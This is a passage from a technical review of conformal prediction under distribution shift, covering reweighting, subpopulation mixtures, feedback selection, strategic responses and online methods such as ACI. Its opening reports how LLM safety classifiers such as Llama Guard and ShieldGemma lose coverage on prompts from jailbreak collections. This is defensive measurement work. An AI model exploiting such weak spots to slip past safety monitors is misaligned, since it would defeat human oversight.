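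Leong repaired the collapsed weights by compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. On a shift to prompts from public jailbreak collections, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, at a nominal level of 90%. But ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again at 64 dimensions, and both classifiers' weights collapsed at 128. Leong did not measure the repair's effect on coverage under other shifts. The weights of the fourth classifier, DeBERTa, had not collapsed. Reweighting raised its coverage from 39.5% to 78.5% after a shift to paraphrased harmful prompts, still well below the nominal level.

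None of these gains is guaranteed. Every calibration prompt was harmless and every shifted prompt counted as harmful, so the labels changed along with the inputs and the shift was not a pure covariate shift. A set with both labels always contains the true one, so the higher coverage may have come largely from such sets, which don't indicate whether a prompt is harmful. Leong did not measure how often they occurred.

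An analyst who knows the cause of a shift may be able to avoid estimating high-dimensional density ratios. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of genetic measurements whose distribution changes because the mix of ancestries in the population has changed. If the distribution of measurements within each ancestry stays the same, and the outcome depends on ancestry only through the measurements, the analyst can weight by ancestry alone, using a ratio of proportions instead of a ratio of densities over thousands of measurements.

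### Unknown mixtures

Often the analyst knows which groups exist but not their proportions in deployment. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, estimate the proportions with a domain classifier, a model that predicts which group an input belongs to. If λₖ is the estimated share of group k, nₖ its number of calibration cases and mₖ(t) the number of those with scores of at most t, the threshold is the smallest t for which

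λ₁ m₁(t)/(n₁ + 1) + … + λ_K m_K(t)/(n_K + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

One version of the method uses the classifier's probabilities for the new input as the shares. If the classifier always tells city calls from rural ones, this amounts to calibrating each group separately, with thresholds of 9 and 18 minutes. A second version averages the probabilities over a batch of unlabelled deployment inputs and uses one threshold for the whole batch. If half the calls in the batch are rural, that threshold is 16 minutes.

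The proof for the first version requires a classifier that is either the best possible or multicalibrated, which means that in every possible mixture, its probabilities are correct on average among inputs that receive the same prediction. The proof for the second requires only multiaccuracy, which means that in every possible mixture, the average predicted probability of each group equals that group's true share. Multiaccuracy can be hard to satisfy, although Wang and colleagues consider it easy. If the possible mixtures include a batch made up entirely of one group, the classifier must assign the whole batch to that group with certainty, so a classifier that gives the correct group an average probability of 90% fails.

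Failing it can have mild consequences. For an all-rural batch, such a classifier would estimate a rural share of 90% and set the threshold at about 17.8 minutes, which covers 88.9% of the calls. The original 10-minute threshold would cover 50%.

Wang and colleagues tested both versions on ImageNet photographs, which they sorted into 26 groups and combined in 100 random mixtures. Both versions reached the target coverage of 95% in every mixture, while ordinary conformal prediction fell short in some. Calibrating for the hardest group also met the target in every mixture, but coverage was far higher than necessary.

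A third version needs no group labels. It keeps the calibration cases whose embeddings are most similar to the new case's and gives the closest ones the largest weights. It reached the target in most of the image mixtures, but no proof guarantees its coverage, and cases with similar embeddings may differ in difficulty. The researchers also used this version to set a threshold for detecting false answers from a language model. They mixed trivia questions and arithmetic problems in varying proportions, and the share of false answers detected varied less between mixtures than with ordinary calibration. In all these experiments, every group in the test mixtures was also in the calibration set. A new kind of case in deployment would violate the method's assumptions.

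### Unlabelled data without an assumed type of shift

Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, drop the assumption that the distribution of outcomes given the input stays the same. Their method for unlabelled data relies on the fact that a classification model scores every label. The unknown true label's score must therefore lie between the lowest and highest scores for that input. As a result, the unknown distribution of the true labels' scores lies between two distributions that the analyst can compute.

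From this they derive an upper limit on the total coverage gap, which they define as the absolute difference in coverage between the two populations, averaged over all nominal levels from 0 to 100%. One form of the limit uses the Wasserstein distance, a measure from optimal transport theory. For scores, this distance is the area between two cumulative distribution functions. An algorithm then searches for calibration weights that minimize the limit.

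The limit is valid for any type of shift, but it may be too loose to be informative because the lowest and highest scores can be far apart. Correia and Louizos also propose a narrower pair of scores, one for a label drawn from the model's own probabilities and one for a label drawn uniformly at random. They found that this pair usually brackets the true scores, but it is not guaranteed to.

Averaging over all nominal levels also hides the loss of coverage at the level the user chose. In the ambulance example, the total coverage gap is 7.5 points, half of the 15 points lost at 90%. Weights that reduce the average gap may not restore 90% coverage, so this method lacks the guarantee that true density ratios give under covariate shift.

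### How much coverage a real disruption can cost

An analyst may not know what kind of shift a real disruption has caused. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, compared eight prediction tasks from one supply-chain database across the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Each task was to predict a field in a business order, such as its payment terms. The models were gradient-boosted decision trees, which add many small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Lee trained them on orders from before February 2020, calibrated them at a nominal level of 90% on half of the orders from February to July, and measured coverage on the other half and on later orders. Each figure below averages 50 runs with different random seeds.

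| Field predicted | Possible values | Importance of top feature | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage, after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 54% | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 51% | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 49% | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Sales group | 459 | 47% | 83.6% | 12.4% |
| Sales office | 25 | 43% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Delivery terms, per item | 13 | 29% | 95.0% | 83.7% |
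| Plant | 35 | 24% | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Delivery terms, per order | 13 | 24% | 95.5% | 87.0% |

Coverage fell by 0.1 to 77.1 points between the two periods. Each calibration set had at least 35,000 orders, so small samples cannot explain the losses. Individual runs also differed widely. For the shipping point, median coverage after July was 89.9%, but a minority of failed runs pulled the mean down to 72.7%. In the three worst tasks, the models' predictions became more confident as coverage fell sharply, so an operator relying on the models' uncertainty would have had no warning.

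Lee found that coverage fell most in models that relied heavily on one feature. Lee measured this reliance as the top feature's share of total importance, based on SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the features that contributed to it. Across the eight tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the drop in coverage. Standard drift tests detected a change in all eight tasks, but their results had almost no correlation with the size of the drop.

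The models for shipping condition and sales group relied most on the sales document number. Only 2% of document numbers occurred in both the training and the test data, so these models depended on values that were absent from the training data. The sales office model also relied heavily on its top feature, but one of its main inputs, the sales organisation, kept most of its values, and coverage did not fall. Reweighting would probably not have restored coverage for the models that relied on document numbers, because a number that never occurs in the calibration data has no finite density ratio.

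Unfamiliar document numbers probably do not fully explain the drop in coverage. When Lee repeated the analysis on data from 2018 and 2019, coverage fell by at most 2 points, even though new orders presumably had new document numbers then too. The number of possible values may also have contributed, since its correlation with the drop was 0.74, but eight tasks were too few to separate its effect from that of reliance on one feature.

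Lee then added eight datasets from other fields. The correlation across all 16 was 0.85, or 0.77 after adjustment for the number of possible values. However, four of the added datasets had no real shift, so good coverage there is weak evidence for the measure. Coverage fell by more than 15 points in only two of the added datasets. Lee's warning threshold of 40% importance, chosen on the supply-chain tasks, flagged the forest-cover dataset, where coverage fell by 81.8 points, but missed the network-attack dataset, where the drop averaged 15.9 points.

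The measure's correlation with the drop in coverage also depends on the type of model. On the supply-chain tasks, it was only 0.30 for random forests and 0.43 for neural networks. Lee suggests that neural networks can lose coverage through many features at once, which the importance of a single feature does not capture.

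## When the system's own decisions change or select the data

A prediction system can itself cause a shift in the data, as an outside event like a pandemic can. It may choose which cases to observe next, or act on only some of its predictions. People may also change their behavior in response to its predictions. Each of these can make the calibration data less like the cases that matter once the system is in use.

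### Choosing what to observe next

Suppose a protein engineer measures the brightness of some random protein sequences, trains a model on them, and uses it to find a brighter one. The search favours sequences whose brightness the model overestimates, so the model's error on the chosen sequence is probably larger than usual. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (2022). The relation between sequence and brightness stays the same, but the distribution of the next sequence depends on the data already measured.

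Ordinary density-ratio weights use the same ratio function for all n + 1 cases, which is correct only if the deployment distribution does not depend on the calibration data. Under feedback it does depend on them, because if a different case had been the new one, the engineer would have trained the model on the other n cases, and the next sequence would have had a different distribution.

Suppose a lab has two protein designs, A and B, and at first chooses between them by tossing a coin. One test of A gives a brightness of 5 and one test of B gives 3. For the next test, the lab picks whichever design has the brightest result so far with probability 0.9, and the other with probability 0.1. It picks A. The ordinary density ratios are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for A and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for B.

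The correct weight for the first test of A is the weight it would have if it had come last. The lab would then have made its choice after seeing B's result of 3 and the new test's result, y. If y is above 3, the rule favours A and the weight is 1.8, as before. If y is below 3, the rule favours B and the weight drops to 0.2. The test of B has a weight of 0.2 either way. The new test's share of the total weight is therefore 47% (1.8/3.8) when y is above 3 and 82% (1.8/2.2) when y is below 3.

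Since y is unknown, the method recomputes the weights for every candidate outcome. Let p₀ be the density of the original inputs, and let p(x | D) be the density of the next input after the system has seen data D. For a candidate y, the weight of calibration case i is proportional to

p(Xᵢ | the other calibration cases and (Xₙ₊₁, y)) / p₀(Xᵢ),

and the weight of the new case is proportional to p(Xₙ₊₁ | all n calibration cases) / p₀(Xₙ₊₁). This is full conformal prediction, so the same n cases serve for training and calibration, and each case's score comes from a model trained on the other n. The threshold is again the weighted (1 − α) quantile.

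Fannjiang and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − α if the densities are exact and the distribution of outcomes for a given input does not change. The selection rule also must not depend on the order of the data, and it may choose only inputs that could have appeared in the original sample. In general, the method must train n + 1 models for every candidate outcome. For ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients, n + 1 models are enough for all candidates, because each prediction is a linear function of the candidate outcome.

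An engineer with plenty of data can avoid the recomputation by setting the calibration cases aside. If those cases are not used to train the model or choose the next input, that input's distribution is fixed once the model is trained, and ordinary density ratios are correct. Fannjiang and colleagues recommend using the intervals to decide how aggressively to search. If an engineer does this with the same calibration data, the selection rule depends on those data, and weights computed for a fixed rule no longer match it.

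The method was tested on a library of 8,192 fluorescent protein variants with known brightness. A ridge regression was trained on 96, 192 or 384 random variants, and the next variant was then drawn with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness). A larger λ favors variants with high predicted brightness more strongly. In 2,000 trials at each setting, with a nominal level of 90%, coverage for blue fluorescence stayed close to 90% and never exceeded 92.4%. However, many intervals spanned the library's whole range of brightness when λ was 4 with 96 training variants, and when λ was 6 with 96 or 192 training variants.

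Ordinary density ratios have no guarantee here, but in this experiment they tended to give more coverage than necessary. The two methods gave more similar intervals with more training data or a smaller λ, because a single case then had less influence on the next choice.

A second experiment used data splitting on proteins from the shell of a virus that carries gene therapies. The researchers trained a neural network on about 7.5 million sequences and calibrated it on 10,000 others. Coverage was very close to 90% for every λ from 1 to 7. The share of infinite intervals was near zero up to λ = 4 but exceeded 17% at λ = 7, where the search had moved far from the original sequences.

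### Several rounds of selection

Laboratories usually repeat this cycle, measuring each new design and retraining the model before choosing another. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extended the proof to any joint distribution that has a density f. Given all n + 1 cases but not their order, the probability that case i came last is

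(sum of f over all orderings with case i last) / (sum of f over all orderings).

Using these probabilities as the shares gives coverage of at least 1 − α, even if the data are not exchangeable. If the data are exchangeable, f is the same for every ordering and each share is 1/(n + 1). Otherwise, the analyst has to know f and evaluate it for (n + 1)! orderings, which is 3,628,800 with nine calibration cases.

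The problem is easier when the selection rule is known. The density f then factors into the probability of choosing each input, given the history before it, and the probability of each outcome, given its input. The outcome probabilities have the same product in every ordering, so they cancel. The analyst needs only the selection probabilities, which a system can compute if it makes the choices itself.

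The computation still grows quickly. After n random cases and t rounds of selection, the number of terms is on the order of (n + 1)(n + 2)…(n + t), or about 52 million for n = 32 and t = 5. Prinster and colleagues therefore use only the selection probabilities of the last d rounds. With d = 2, the same example requires about 1,300 terms, but the coverage guarantee applies only to the exact weights.

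The researchers tested the approximation in 1,000 trials of five design rounds each, starting with 32 variants from the same fluorescent protein library. With d = 2, coverage never fell below the nominal level, but with weights that accounted for only one round of feedback, it fell short in the second, third and fourth rounds. With a neural network and a separate calibration set, depths of 3 and 4 maintained coverage for ten rounds, though some intervals were infinite. The researchers also tested active learning, in which the system requests measurements where the model is most uncertain. A depth of 3 maintained coverage over 70 steps, while unweighted conformal prediction and ACI both fell short.

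To compute the weights, the analyst must be able to rerun the selection rule on reordered data to find out what it would have done if the same cases had arrived in another order. A log of the system's past choices is not enough. If staff pick from a shortlist using their own judgement, the selection probabilities are unknown. The rule must also be random enough. If it always picks the top prediction, most reorderings have probability zero, nearly all the weight goes to the new case, and the interval is usually infinite. Prinster and colleagues found that limiting the selection probabilities restricted how far the search could move in each round, which kept the intervals finite without losing coverage.

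A simpler alternative is to avoid using the original calibration set to make any later choice, and to apply ordinary density ratios in each round. But that set never grows, and the search may move further from it with each round.

### Acting on only some predictions

A system can also select cases after making its predictions. Suppose an ambulance service's model gives each call a set of possible urgency levels, with a nominal level of 90%. If the set contains only one level, the software assigns it automatically; otherwise a human dispatcher decides. Of 1,000 calls, 600 get a single level, which is correct 86% of the time. The other 400 get larger sets, which contain the true level 96% of the time. Overall coverage is

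0.6 × 86% + 0.4 × 96% = 90%.

The software acts alone on the 600 calls and is wrong about 84 of them (14%), more than the 60 expected at a 10% miss rate. The calls with larger prediction sets bring average coverage up to 90%, but a person reviews those calls anyway.

The shortfall can be much larger when the system acts on few cases. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an earlier analysis of drug-discovery data by Jin and Candès, in which the nominal miss rate was 1%. Among compounds whose prediction set contained only the label "active", more than 30% of the sets were wrong. If such sets made up 2% of all sets, their errors would add only about 0.6 percentage points to the overall miss rate, which could still meet the 1% target.

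Selection-conditional coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the outcome, given that the system selected the case. Recalibrating on only the calibration cases that also have single-answer sets does not quite achieve this, because the calibration scores helped determine which sets have a single answer, whereas the new case's score did not. Jin and Ren's Joint Mondrian Conformal Inference (JOMI) corrects for this difference separately for each selected case.

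1. Take a candidate outcome y for the new case.
2. Swap the new case with one of the calibration cases, and run the selection rule again.
3. Keep that calibration case if the rule would select it in the new case's place. Repeat this for every calibration case; those kept form the reference set.
4. Compute an ordinary conformal threshold from the scores in the reference set, and include y if its score is no higher.

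When y is the true outcome, the new case and the members of the reference set are all equally likely to be in the new position, even given that the rule selected the case in that position. The rank argument therefore holds within this smaller group. For some rules, the reference set is easy to find. If a hospital selects the K new patients with the highest predicted risk, the reference set consists of the calibration patients whose predicted risk is above that of every unselected new patient.

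The selection rule in JOMI can be deterministic, and the method does not require selection probabilities. The analyst must be able to rerun the rule, and its result must not depend on the order of the calibration cases. The calibration cases and the new case must also be exchangeable before selection.

Jin and Ren tested JOMI on hospital records, predicting how long patients would stay in intensive care. They used 3,000 stays for calibration and 2,000 for testing, and selected patients whose preliminary interval was no more than five days wide. Ordinary conformal intervals covered too few of these patients' outcomes, while JOMI reached the nominal level by widening the intervals. At high nominal levels, ordinary intervals also covered too few outcomes among patients whose interval ended before day six. A hospital planning its beds would probably rely on these short or early-ending intervals.

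Selection can also raise coverage, and whether it raises or lowers it may depend on the nonconformity score. In data on 41,127 compounds screened for activity against HIV, one score gave too little coverage for the compounds with the lowest predicted activity and too much for those with the highest, while another score did the reverse.

Coverage can fall again if the system makes another selection after the repair. Suppose JOMI adds a second urgency level to 100 of the 600 single-answer sets, and those 100 include 24 of the 84 errors. If the added level is the true one in those 24, coverage across the 600 calls rises to 90%. But if the software now acts only on the 500 sets that still have one answer, 60 of those are wrong, so coverage is 88%. The guarantee applies to the original selection of 600 calls, not to the 500 selected from them.

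### Outcomes seen only after action

Sometimes a decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome, which is called the selective labels problem. A bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and a clinic learns a patient's blood value only if it orders the test. JOMI does not solve this problem, because the calibration cases with known outcomes have already been through this selection and new cases have not.

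Suppose a clinic's model predicts a blood value from symptoms, and the clinic tests only the 80% of patients whom the model flags. The absolute error is spread evenly between 0 and 10 units for flagged patients and between 0 and 20 for the rest. Calibrating on the tested patients gives a 90% threshold of 9 units, which covers 90% of flagged patients and 45% of the others. Coverage across all patients is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 45% = 81%. Coverage calculated from the clinic's records would still be 90%, because the records contain no outcomes for untested patients. An online method that adjusts after each miss could not correct this, because it would never observe the misses among those patients.

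Density ratios cannot help if the clinic never tests unflagged patients, because it then has no results from them to weight. The clinic could instead test a random 5% of them. Out of 10,000 patients, it would then have results for all 8,000 who were flagged and 100 of the 2,000 who were not. Weighting each result by one over the probability of testing that patient gives each unflagged result a weight of 20. The threshold rises to 10 units, which covers all flagged patients and half of the others, or 90% overall. To cover 90% of the unflagged patients, the clinic would have to calibrate on their 100 results alone.

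Doctors may also order tests because of something they notice but don't record, such as a patient's pallor. Tested patients may then be sicker than untested patients with the same recorded symptoms, so weights based on those symptoms are wrong. Random testing of the remaining patients would still work, because the clinic knows whether each result came from a doctor's order or from the random draw.

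### People who respond to the prediction

A spammer who knows how a filter scores messages can reword them until the filter's prediction set no longer includes "spam". *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2024) protects against this by calibrating on the worst response. The analyst specifies the ways people might alter their inputs, usually including no change. For each calibration case, the method computes the true outcome's score after each of these alterations and keeps the highest. It then computes the usual conformal threshold from these highest scores.

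The rank argument still works because the method treats every case the same way. With probability at least 1 − α, the highest score for a new case is below the threshold, and its prediction set then contains the true outcome whichever of the specified alterations the person makes.

The guarantee assumes that people change their inputs without changing the outcome. This is reasonable for spam, since a reworded advertisement is still spam. It is less reasonable for a student who starts studying harder after learning that a model predicts they will drop out. The method also assumes that people's responses can depend on the score but not on the calibrated threshold. Someone who knows the threshold might change their input just enough to get past it. The analyst can allow for this by including responses of many strengths.

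The specified set must also contain the actual response, or one close to it. If it contains only a close one, coverage can fall below 1 − α by up to the average total variation distance between the altered inputs from the actual response and those from the closest specified response. This bound is useful only if the responses involve some randomness, because two deterministic responses that produce even slightly different inputs have a distance of 1.

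Csillag and colleagues tested the method on student dropout, spam and online shopping data, using simulated responses and a nominal level of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered between 15% and 76% of outcomes, and the strategic version between 87% and 92%. Coverage improved most for a spam classifier, from 15% to 91%, but its prediction sets grew by an average of 1.06 labels. With only two possible labels, some of these sets must have contained both, which makes them uninformative. When the researchers trained the classifier to account for altered messages, the sets grew by only 0.38 labels.

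These results apply when people respond as the analyst assumed. In simulations, coverage could fall below the nominal level when people made more effort to change their inputs than the calibration allowed for. Allowing for enough effort at the start largely prevented this.

### Robots whose plans change people's behaviour

A self-driving car can change the pedestrian's path it is predicting, because the pedestrian reacts to the car. Calibration data collected while the car drives slowly may show that pedestrians stay close to their predicted paths. The car can then plan a faster route with less clearance, but pedestrians may react differently to a faster car. New calibration data would change the required clearance, and therefore the route again.

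*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by limiting how much each new plan can change the pedestrian's behaviour.

1. Start with a plan that keeps a clearance known to be safe, such as 2 metres from the predicted path in addition to the usual safety margin.
2. Carry out the plan many times, and record the pedestrian's largest deviation from the predicted path in each run. Use a conformal quantile of these deviations as the clearance required for the current plan.
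3. Add the furthest that the pedestrian's path could move in response to the new plan. This is a constant multiplied by the largest change in the car's controls at any moment.
4. Find a new plan that keeps the larger clearance, and repeat the process.

Suppose the quantile is 1.2 metres, and the pedestrian's path moves by at most 0.5 metres for each 1 m/s² change in the car's acceleration. If the new plan changes the acceleration by no more than 0.4 m/s², the path moves by at most 0.2 metres, so a clearance of 1.4 metres is enough.

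The guarantee for each plan is training-conditional, so the method uses a stricter quantile than ordinary conformal prediction. To be 95% confident of at least 90% coverage, it needs at least 150 runs. With 150 runs, the quantile is the largest deviation recorded, and with 600 it is about the 95th percentile. Each new plan requires a fresh set of runs before the next update.

The method needs a limit on how strongly the pedestrian can react to the car, but not a full model of the pedestrian. This limit may be hard to find for someone deciding whether to cross. A slightly faster car could make them wait instead of stepping into the road, which would move their path by several metres. The limit would have to be large enough to allow for this, and even a small change to the car's plan would then require a large clearance. The proof also assumes that the car follows a fixed sequence of controls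 during each run, without reacting to what the pedestrian does.

A robot can cause errors by changing its own policy, even if nobody reacts to the change. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) compares several ways of modifying a robot's policy to avoid danger, with 500 runs at each setting. Steering the robot back towards recorded safe paths after an alert achieved roughly the intended error rate. With the other methods, stricter settings barely reduced the error rate, probably because the modified policies led the robot into unfamiliar states and actions.

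*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) adjusts a robot's caution around people as it observes their behaviour, rather than limiting in advance how they might react to a new plan.

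## Online methods that adjust to their own errors

The repairs described so far require some knowledge of when the change began, how likely each input is in deployment, or how strongly people can react. An online method needs none of this, provided it receives each outcome soon after predicting it. It enlarges its prediction sets when they miss the outcome too often and shrinks them when they miss too rarely. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data.

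### The ACI update and its long-run bound

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced ACI, on which most later online methods build. At step t, ACI replaces the allowed miss rate α with a working miss rate α(t), and its threshold is the 1 − α(t) quantile of past scores. When the outcome arrives, err(t) is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and the working rate for the next step is

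α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)),

where γ is a step size chosen by the user. Gibbs and Candès used α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005 in their experiments. A miss then lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits undo one miss. If the working rate drops below 0, the set contains every possible outcome. If it rises above 1, the set is empty.

The proof of long-run coverage takes three steps.

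1. One update changes the working rate by less than γ. Below 0 the set contains everything, so the next result is a hit and the rate rises. Above 1 the set is empty, so the next result is a miss and the rate falls. The working rate therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
2. Let M be the number of misses in the first T steps. Adding up the T updates gives α(T+1) − α(1) = γ(αT − M).
3. Dividing by γT gives M/T − α = (α(1) − α(T+1))/(γT). By the first step, the size of this difference is at most (max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ)/(γT).

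The proof requires no assumptions about how the data arose, so the bound holds even if an adversary chose them. With α and α(1) both 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound equals 181/T, so the average miss rate is within about 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps and within about 1.8 points after 10,000.

The bound is much tighter for excess misses, which matter most for safety. The working rate starts at 0.1 and cannot fall below −0.005, so the number of misses can exceed its target by at most 0.105/0.005 = 21. After 10,000 steps, ACI has missed at most 1,021 times. The figure of 181 comes from the opposite error, too few misses, which occurs when the intervals are wider than necessary.

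A larger step size tightens the bound and shortens the reaction to a run of misses:

| Step size γ | Bound after 1,000 steps | Bound after 10,000 steps | Misses in a row, from a working rate of 0.1, before the interval is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 18.1 points | 1.81 points | 23 |
| 0.05 | 1.9 points | 0.19 points | 3 |
| 1 | 0.19 points | 0.019 points | 1 |

The step size in the last row, γ = 1, gives the best bound but would be the worst choice in practice. A single miss takes the working rate from 0.1 to −0.8, so the next eight intervals are infinite. Gibbs and Candès warn that large step sizes make ACI swing between sets that are too large and sets that are too small.

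Coverage recovers slowly when the step size γ is small. Gibbs and Candès analyse a simplified, noise-free version of the update, in which the actual miss rate changes linearly with the working rate on either side of the correct value. Suppose a bridge closes, so an ambulance service now needs a working rate of 0.02 to get 90% coverage. In their model, coverage first drops to about 82.7%. With γ = 0.005, the shortfall halves about every 150 calls, and coverage reaches 89% after about 430 calls.

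ACI adjusted fast enough for stock prices. Gibbs and Candès predicted the square of each day's return, using a standard volatility model refitted to the previous 1,250 trading days. Over 500-day windows, ACI's coverage stayed as close to 90% as it would if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. With a fixed working rate, coverage sometimes fell well short, as for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI performed well on all twelve stocks they examined, and they plotted the four on which the fixed rate clearly failed.

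### What a correct average permits

The proof of ACI's long-run guarantee uses no property of conformal prediction. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström (2024), in *Beyond Conformal Predictors*, point out that it requires only that the prediction set be empty when the working rate is 1 or more and contain all outcomes when the rate is 0 or less. Even random sets satisfy the bound at rates in between, so the guarantee is no evidence that the underlying intervals are good. In the paper's experiments on non-exchangeable data, ACI sets from ordinary models without conformal calibration were about as informative as conformal ones. They were sometimes better, because the model could train on the data that conformal prediction would have reserved for calibration.

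The extreme case is the forecaster from the first section, whose sets contain either every outcome or none. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) use forecasters of this kind in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* to distinguish the gap in average coverage from the average of the gaps. Here the gap in average coverage is zero, but coverage is 10 points too high on nine days out of ten and 90 points too low on the tenth, so the average gap is 18 points.

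Coverage can fail in the same way at hazardous moments, even if none of the prediction sets look odd. Suppose a system makes 10,000 predictions, 100 of them at hazardous moments, and misses at all 100 of those and at 900 of the 9,900 ordinary moments. With 1,000 misses, its overall coverage is exactly 90%, but its coverage is 0% at hazardous moments and 90.9% at ordinary ones.

ACI can produce this pattern if hazardous moments come singly, say one every 100 steps, and each produces an error above the current threshold. Over 10,000 steps, a fixed threshold that covered 90% of ordinary moments would miss 1,090 times. ACI widens its intervals after each missed hazard, but the next 99 steps are ordinary. It therefore prevents 90 misses at ordinary moments and none at hazardous ones, which brings the total down to 1,000.

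ACI does better when the hazard persists. In an unbroken run of 100 hazardous steps, it would miss at most 23 times in a row with γ = 0.005 before its interval became infinite. At ten predictions a second, those 23 misses would still last more than two seconds.

### Later methods, by the problem they address

Users must choose γ before they know how fast the data will change. In *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, Jun and Ohn (2026) describe ACI as highly sensitive to this choice and list several remedies. AgACI, from 2022, runs copies of ACI with different step sizes and combines their predictions. DtACI, which the inventors of ACI published in 2024, tunes the step size as the data arrive.

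Other methods address coverage over short periods, since coverage can be good on average over a year but very poor in one week. Many of them update the threshold directly, raising it by η(1 − α) after a miss and lowering it by ηα after a hit, where η is the step size. This is gradient descent on the quantile loss, which is 1 − α times the amount by which the score exceeds the threshold, or α times the amount by which it falls short. Strongly adaptive methods, introduced in 2023, limit the regret over every interval of time, which is the extra loss compared with the best fixed threshold for that interval.

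Low regret does not guarantee coverage, as Gui and colleagues note. Suppose every score is 1 and the threshold at step t is 1 − 1/t. Every prediction set then misses, yet the total loss over 10,000 steps is only about 9, compared with 0 for the best fixed threshold. Correct coverage over short periods would not have helped in the hazard example either, because each block of 100 steps already contains exactly ten misses, one of them at the hazardous moment. Some online methods also control coverage within groups of cases that the user specifies.

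ACI reacts only to past misses, even when the next change is predictable. Conformal PID control, named after the proportional-integral-derivative controllers used in engineering, adds two terms to the threshold update. One corrects for the accumulated excess of misses, and the other forecasts future scores. A delivery company could use such a forecast to widen its intervals before the holiday rush. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström note that ACI is a special case of this method.

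With a constant step size, the threshold keeps fluctuating even if the data stop changing. A 2024 method shrinks the step size at step t to c/t^(1−β), for some β between 0 and 1. If the scores lie between 0 and B, the miss rate over the first T steps is within ((B + c)/c)T^(−β) of the target on any sequence. If β is below 1/2 and the scores are independent draws from one suitable distribution, the threshold also converges to the correct quantile. However, the threshold responds slowly to changes that come late. With B = c = 1 and β = 0.4, a miss at step 10,000 raises it by less than 0.004.

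Jun and Ohn address a different cause of delay. ACI's calibration scores are usually the errors the model made when it issued each prediction, so after a shift many of them come from outdated models. Whenever a new outcome arrives, their method recalculates all the errors in a recent window, using the error the current model would make on each case if that case were left out of its training data. Refitting the model for every case would be too slow, but for kernel ridge regression and similar methods this error equals the model's ordinary error on case i divided by 1 − Sᵢᵢ, where Sᵢᵢ measures how much that case's own outcome influences its prediction.

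For a window of n cases, this reduces the number of operations at each step from order n⁴ to order n². Because the method keeps the ACI update, it also keeps the long-run guarantee. Jun and Ohn report coverage close to the nominal level, with intervals up to about 30% narrower than those of existing online methods. The formula does not apply to models such as decision trees, which would have to be refitted repeatedly for the recalculation.

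Liang and colleagues assume independent data whose distribution may change, and aim for coverage close to 90% at each step, given the past. They do not require coverage to hold on every possible sequence. Their method works in rounds, each up to three times as long as the one before. It keeps one threshold throughout a round, then uses that round's scores to set the threshold for the next. If it detects drift, it ends the round early and starts again with short rounds. The test for drift compares the number of outcomes covered in each recent stretch with the number expected, and divides the difference by the square root of the stretch's length. It checks stretches with many different starting points, because a period of too many misses can cancel out an earlier period of too few.

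With N abrupt changes in T steps, the coverage gaps total at most order √((N + 1)T), up to logarithmic factors, and no method that sets its threshold from past scores can do better in the worst case. However, the theorem's constants are very conservative. If the method begins a new calibration round at step 10,000, the theorem's alarm threshold is so high that the alarm would take about 7,500 steps to trigger even if every prediction set missed. A practical system would need a much lower alarm threshold.

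### The cost of a tight average on stable data

Users rarely know in advance whether their data will drift. Gui and colleagues therefore asked how much worse a method performs on stable data if it must also protect against arbitrary sequences. They require the long-run miss rate to stay within κT^(−β) of α at every time T, on every possible sequence. A larger β makes the requirement stricter. With β = 1, the number of misses may differ from its target by at most a constant, as in ACI with a fixed step size. With β = 1/2, the permitted difference grows in proportion to √T.

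They compare each method with an oracle that knows the distribution and has exactly 90% coverage at every step. They measure the difference as the expected number of steps at which only one of the two covers the outcome. For independent draws from one distribution, they prove that the smallest achievable number is of order √T when β is at most 1/2, and of order T^β when β is larger. Learning the right threshold from data already leads to order √T such steps, so the long-run requirement raises the rate only when β is above 1/2.

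The change comes at β = 1/2 because chance alone makes the oracle's miss count vary in proportion to √T. Over 10,000 steps, the count has a standard deviation of 30. With κ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the requirement allows a difference of about 315 misses, which the oracle will almost never reach. With β = 0.7, it allows only about 8, so the oracle would have to depart repeatedly from the correct set to meet it.

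Gui and colleagues achieve the best rate with a simple modification of split conformal prediction. Before each prediction, the method checks the difference between the number of misses so far and the target number.

- If another miss would take the difference above the upper limit, the method returns every possible outcome, which guarantees a hit.
- If another hit would take it below the lower limit, the method returns the empty set, which guarantees a miss.
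- Otherwise it returns the ordinary split conformal set, calibrated on all past scores.

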